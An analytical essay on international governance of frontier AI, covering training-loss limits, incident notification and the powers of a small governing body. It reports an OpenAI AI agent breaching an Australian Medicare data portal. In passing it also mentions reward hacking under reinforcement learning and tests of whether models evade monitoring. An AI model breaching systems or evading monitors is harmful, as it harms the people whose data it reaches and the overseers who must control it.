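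OpenAI suggested perplexity as the main measure. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, or token. If it gave the tokens that actually followed the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its loss L and its perplexity are

L = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n and perplexity = e^L.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing at random among four options. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

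Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers first train a model to predict text and then improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. The second stage can make the model much more capable without changing the loss from the first. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his figures for four OpenAI models, with ability scores from an index that Anthropic uses internally.

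| Model | Loss after the first stage | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that prohibited any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan added that developers could manipulate the measure. He also said that a limit on the first stage might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue rewards in unintended ways. He preferred a mix of ability tests, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, on-site external auditors, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build its successor.

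Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at that figure, so the same threshold would now miss most of these models.

The OpenAI proposal also lacks a decision procedure. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, and that it gives governments no specific role. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block training or deployment. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.

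Amodei's version deals better with a company that refuses to join, because a law binds it anyway. But American law does not bind Chinese developers. If the American companies stopped at an agreed limit and the Chinese companies did not, the Chinese companies would reach that limit in roughly three to seven months, given the current gap. A voluntary agreement might provide that much time, and it could start sooner than a treaty. The two approaches may still merge, since the companies were also discussing coordinated oversight with the US government in early December, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*.

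### Harm to countries outside the group

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He disclosed it on 23 September, the day the UN Security Council first met on the safety risks of frontier AI, according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

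Australia is a close American ally, but it was not warned promptly, and it would have no seat on a council of the United States and China. The harm was small. The three-month delay is more worrying, because the leading developers are about three months ahead of the best open-weight model. A government that does not know it has been attacked cannot protect its other systems or warn its neighbours.

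The World Internet Conference, an international organisation founded in China, makes a broader version of this argument. It counts about 400 documented AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, and concludes that no country can escape the effects. Part of the increase probably reflects more reporting and wider use of AI, and most incidents do not involve frontier models, so the figures do not measure the danger from the systems a small body would control.

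Harm to outsiders does not by itself mean that every state needs a vote on training runs. A duty to notify would have helped Australia more than a vote. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took five months to agree on a convention that obliges states to warn others of a nuclear accident that might affect them. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But a deal between two states does not ordinarily give a third the right to a warning.

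### What has to stay secret

The case for a small group is strongest when wider knowledge would be dangerous. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had helped them find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery because an attacker could use this information before others have changed their systems.

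More than two companies and one government already knew about the discovery. A British cyber agency official confirmed that it was valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Gongora's *Digital security* reports that the head of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, had also received a briefing. Everyone else got public advice to move to newer encryption standards, but not the information needed to judge how urgent the move was. The two companies plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. Britain's target is 2031 for its most important services and 2035 for the rest.

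The US government learned of the weaknesses first, and it also runs the NSA, which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. It could in principle have used the weaknesses for espionage before warning other countries. There is no evidence that it did, but other governments have to trust that it didn't.

The episode supports restricting access to the methods. It gives much less support for restricting who decides when to warn the public, because other countries needed to know only the conclusion and the remedy. Secrecy also may not last long. The companies argue that slowing their research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and the companies may well be right if their rivals are only months behind.

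### The competing proposals

Supporters of starting with a few capable states can point to the concentration of chips. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has said he would like the G7 and G20 to take up AI because they are more focused than the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. A limit on training would need both the United States and China, and only the G20 includes both. Britain plans to put AI safeguards at the top of the agenda when it hosts the G20 in 2027, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding.

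The World Internet Conference calls for a system centred on the UN, with help for countries that lack expertise. This would give a say to states that might suffer from accidents and to those that want access to the benefits. The UN is less well placed to enforce limits on the leading developers. France argued in September that frontier AI falls within the Security Council's responsibilities because it can help people carry out biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Any binding measure there would already need the consent of the United States and China, so a council of those two countries would have fewer participants but no stricter a veto.

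The American position is an obstacle to every version. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned at the Security Council meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An organisation without the United States could regulate only the data centres that received 22% of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026. The incident deal with China suggests that the United States will accept narrow agreements it negotiates itself. For now, a small body with narrow duties is probably the most it would join.

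#### The September call

On 21 September, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a statement that fell between these positions. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and from the European Commission. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

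The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the statement. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the statement does not create an institution or specify the thresholds. It also does not set out who would vote. Stubb prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN, but DCNews reports that he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN connection.

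The power to convene states is modest, and a meeting called after a model has crossed a threshold may come too late to prevent harm. Still, the signatories have some leverage, even without the two AI powers among them. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the group persuaded Japan and South Korea to join, it would include three of the six places that matter most to chip supply. It is unclear whether these three governments would ever use that position against the United States, since they all depend on it for their security.

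#### Shares instead of votes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a model without an international body. Private companies would develop AGI under the law of their host country, and governments, pension funds and individuals around the world could buy shares in them, so foreigners would receive part of the profits. A project would need the support of both the company and the host government, which is one more check than a purely governmental project would have.

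Broad shareholding would require few changes from existing companies and could begin without a treaty. One objection is that it rewards founders and early investors for taking risks with everyone's safety. Host governments could partly address this by taxing very large gains. It is less clear how shareholding would give outsiders a say. A poor country that invested $100 million in a company worth $1 trillion would own 0.01% of it. Even a large stake may carry little influence. Alphabet, Google's parent, sells some shares without votes, and its two founders hold about half of the votes. Investors who profit from faster deployment may also do a poor job of protecting safety. Broad shareholding is therefore better suited to sharing benefits than to deciding when a system is too dangerous to run.

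### What a small group gains and risks

A small group can act quickly, and the June order shows that one government can act in days. Two rivals that each have a veto may be much slower unless dangerous work pauses automatically while they negotiate.

The members could also use safety rules to protect their lead. Suppose the United States and China forbid any new developer to train a model above a certain level, but exempt their existing developers. The rule would reduce the number of dangerous projects and preserve the two countries' control of a valuable industry. An outsider would have trouble telling which purpose mattered more. The NPT recognises only the five states that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and no state has been added since. If an AI treaty gives its founders special status, they may keep it for just as long.

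A government could also misuse its power to withdraw dangerous models domestically. It could withdraw a model because the developer had offended it, or allow a favoured company to proceed. A second country with access to the evidence would provide some check on this, unless the two governments agreed to overlook each other's misuse.

Whether excluded states would comply depends on what the body asks of them. In the next few years, a treaty on training could work without their approval, because the members and their suppliers could refuse to sell them chips. This gets harder as training requires less computation and open models spread. The body would then need dozens of governments to inspect data centres and prosecute misuse under rules they had no part in writing. Weak legitimacy would therefore mostly cause problems later, and a body that waits until it needs outsiders before offering them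 anything will bargain from a weaker position.

### Limiting the power of a small body

States without a vote could attend meetings as observers, see non-secret evidence and question the members. This would have given Australia a place to raise its complaint, but no power to change the outcome. The founding treaty should guarantee observers' seats so that no member could block them, as Russia did at the CCW.

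The body could publish each decision with the votes and the reasons for them, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. The announcement on cryptography similarly included the warning but not the methods. Members could use this secrecy to hide commercial motives, so a panel of experts from other countries could read the withheld details and report whether the evidence supported the decision.

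The body could automatically give a seat to any state that passes a set test, such as being home to a developer within six months of the frontier. China would pass that test today. Automatic admission would prevent a single member from blocking an applicant, as China has blocked India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But it would also reward countries for building the systems the body is supposed to restrain. Adding a few elected seats for states without frontier developers would weaken that incentive.

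The founders' special rights could expire after five years unless a wider group of states renewed them. This would give the founders a reason to offer the other states acceptable terms. The safety limits should stay in force even if those rights expire, because otherwise a member could escape the limits by blocking the renewal.

**Benefit sharing.** Members could offer compliant states cheap access to advanced models, computing power and help with testing. This resembles the payments that helped developing countries join the Montreal Protocol. Online access would be safer than giving states copies of the weights, because members could suspend it if a state broke the rules. But recipients would then depend on the members, so they might reasonably ask for an independent ruling before any suspension.

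**Review by a wider assembly.** The body could tighten a limit at once but would have to wait 60 days before loosening one. If a majority of all 193 UN members (97 states) objected within that time, the stricter limit would remain. This would let the small group act quickly in an emergency and protect other states when they most need it, which is when two rivals agree to take a risk with everyone else's safety. The review would not help if the danger came from the body's refusal to adopt a limit.

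The United States would almost certainly reject an assembly that could overrule it, and China might too once its own companies were affected. An assembly that could only send a decision back once would constrain them less. They could still confirm the looser limit, but they would first have to hear the objections and answer them in public.
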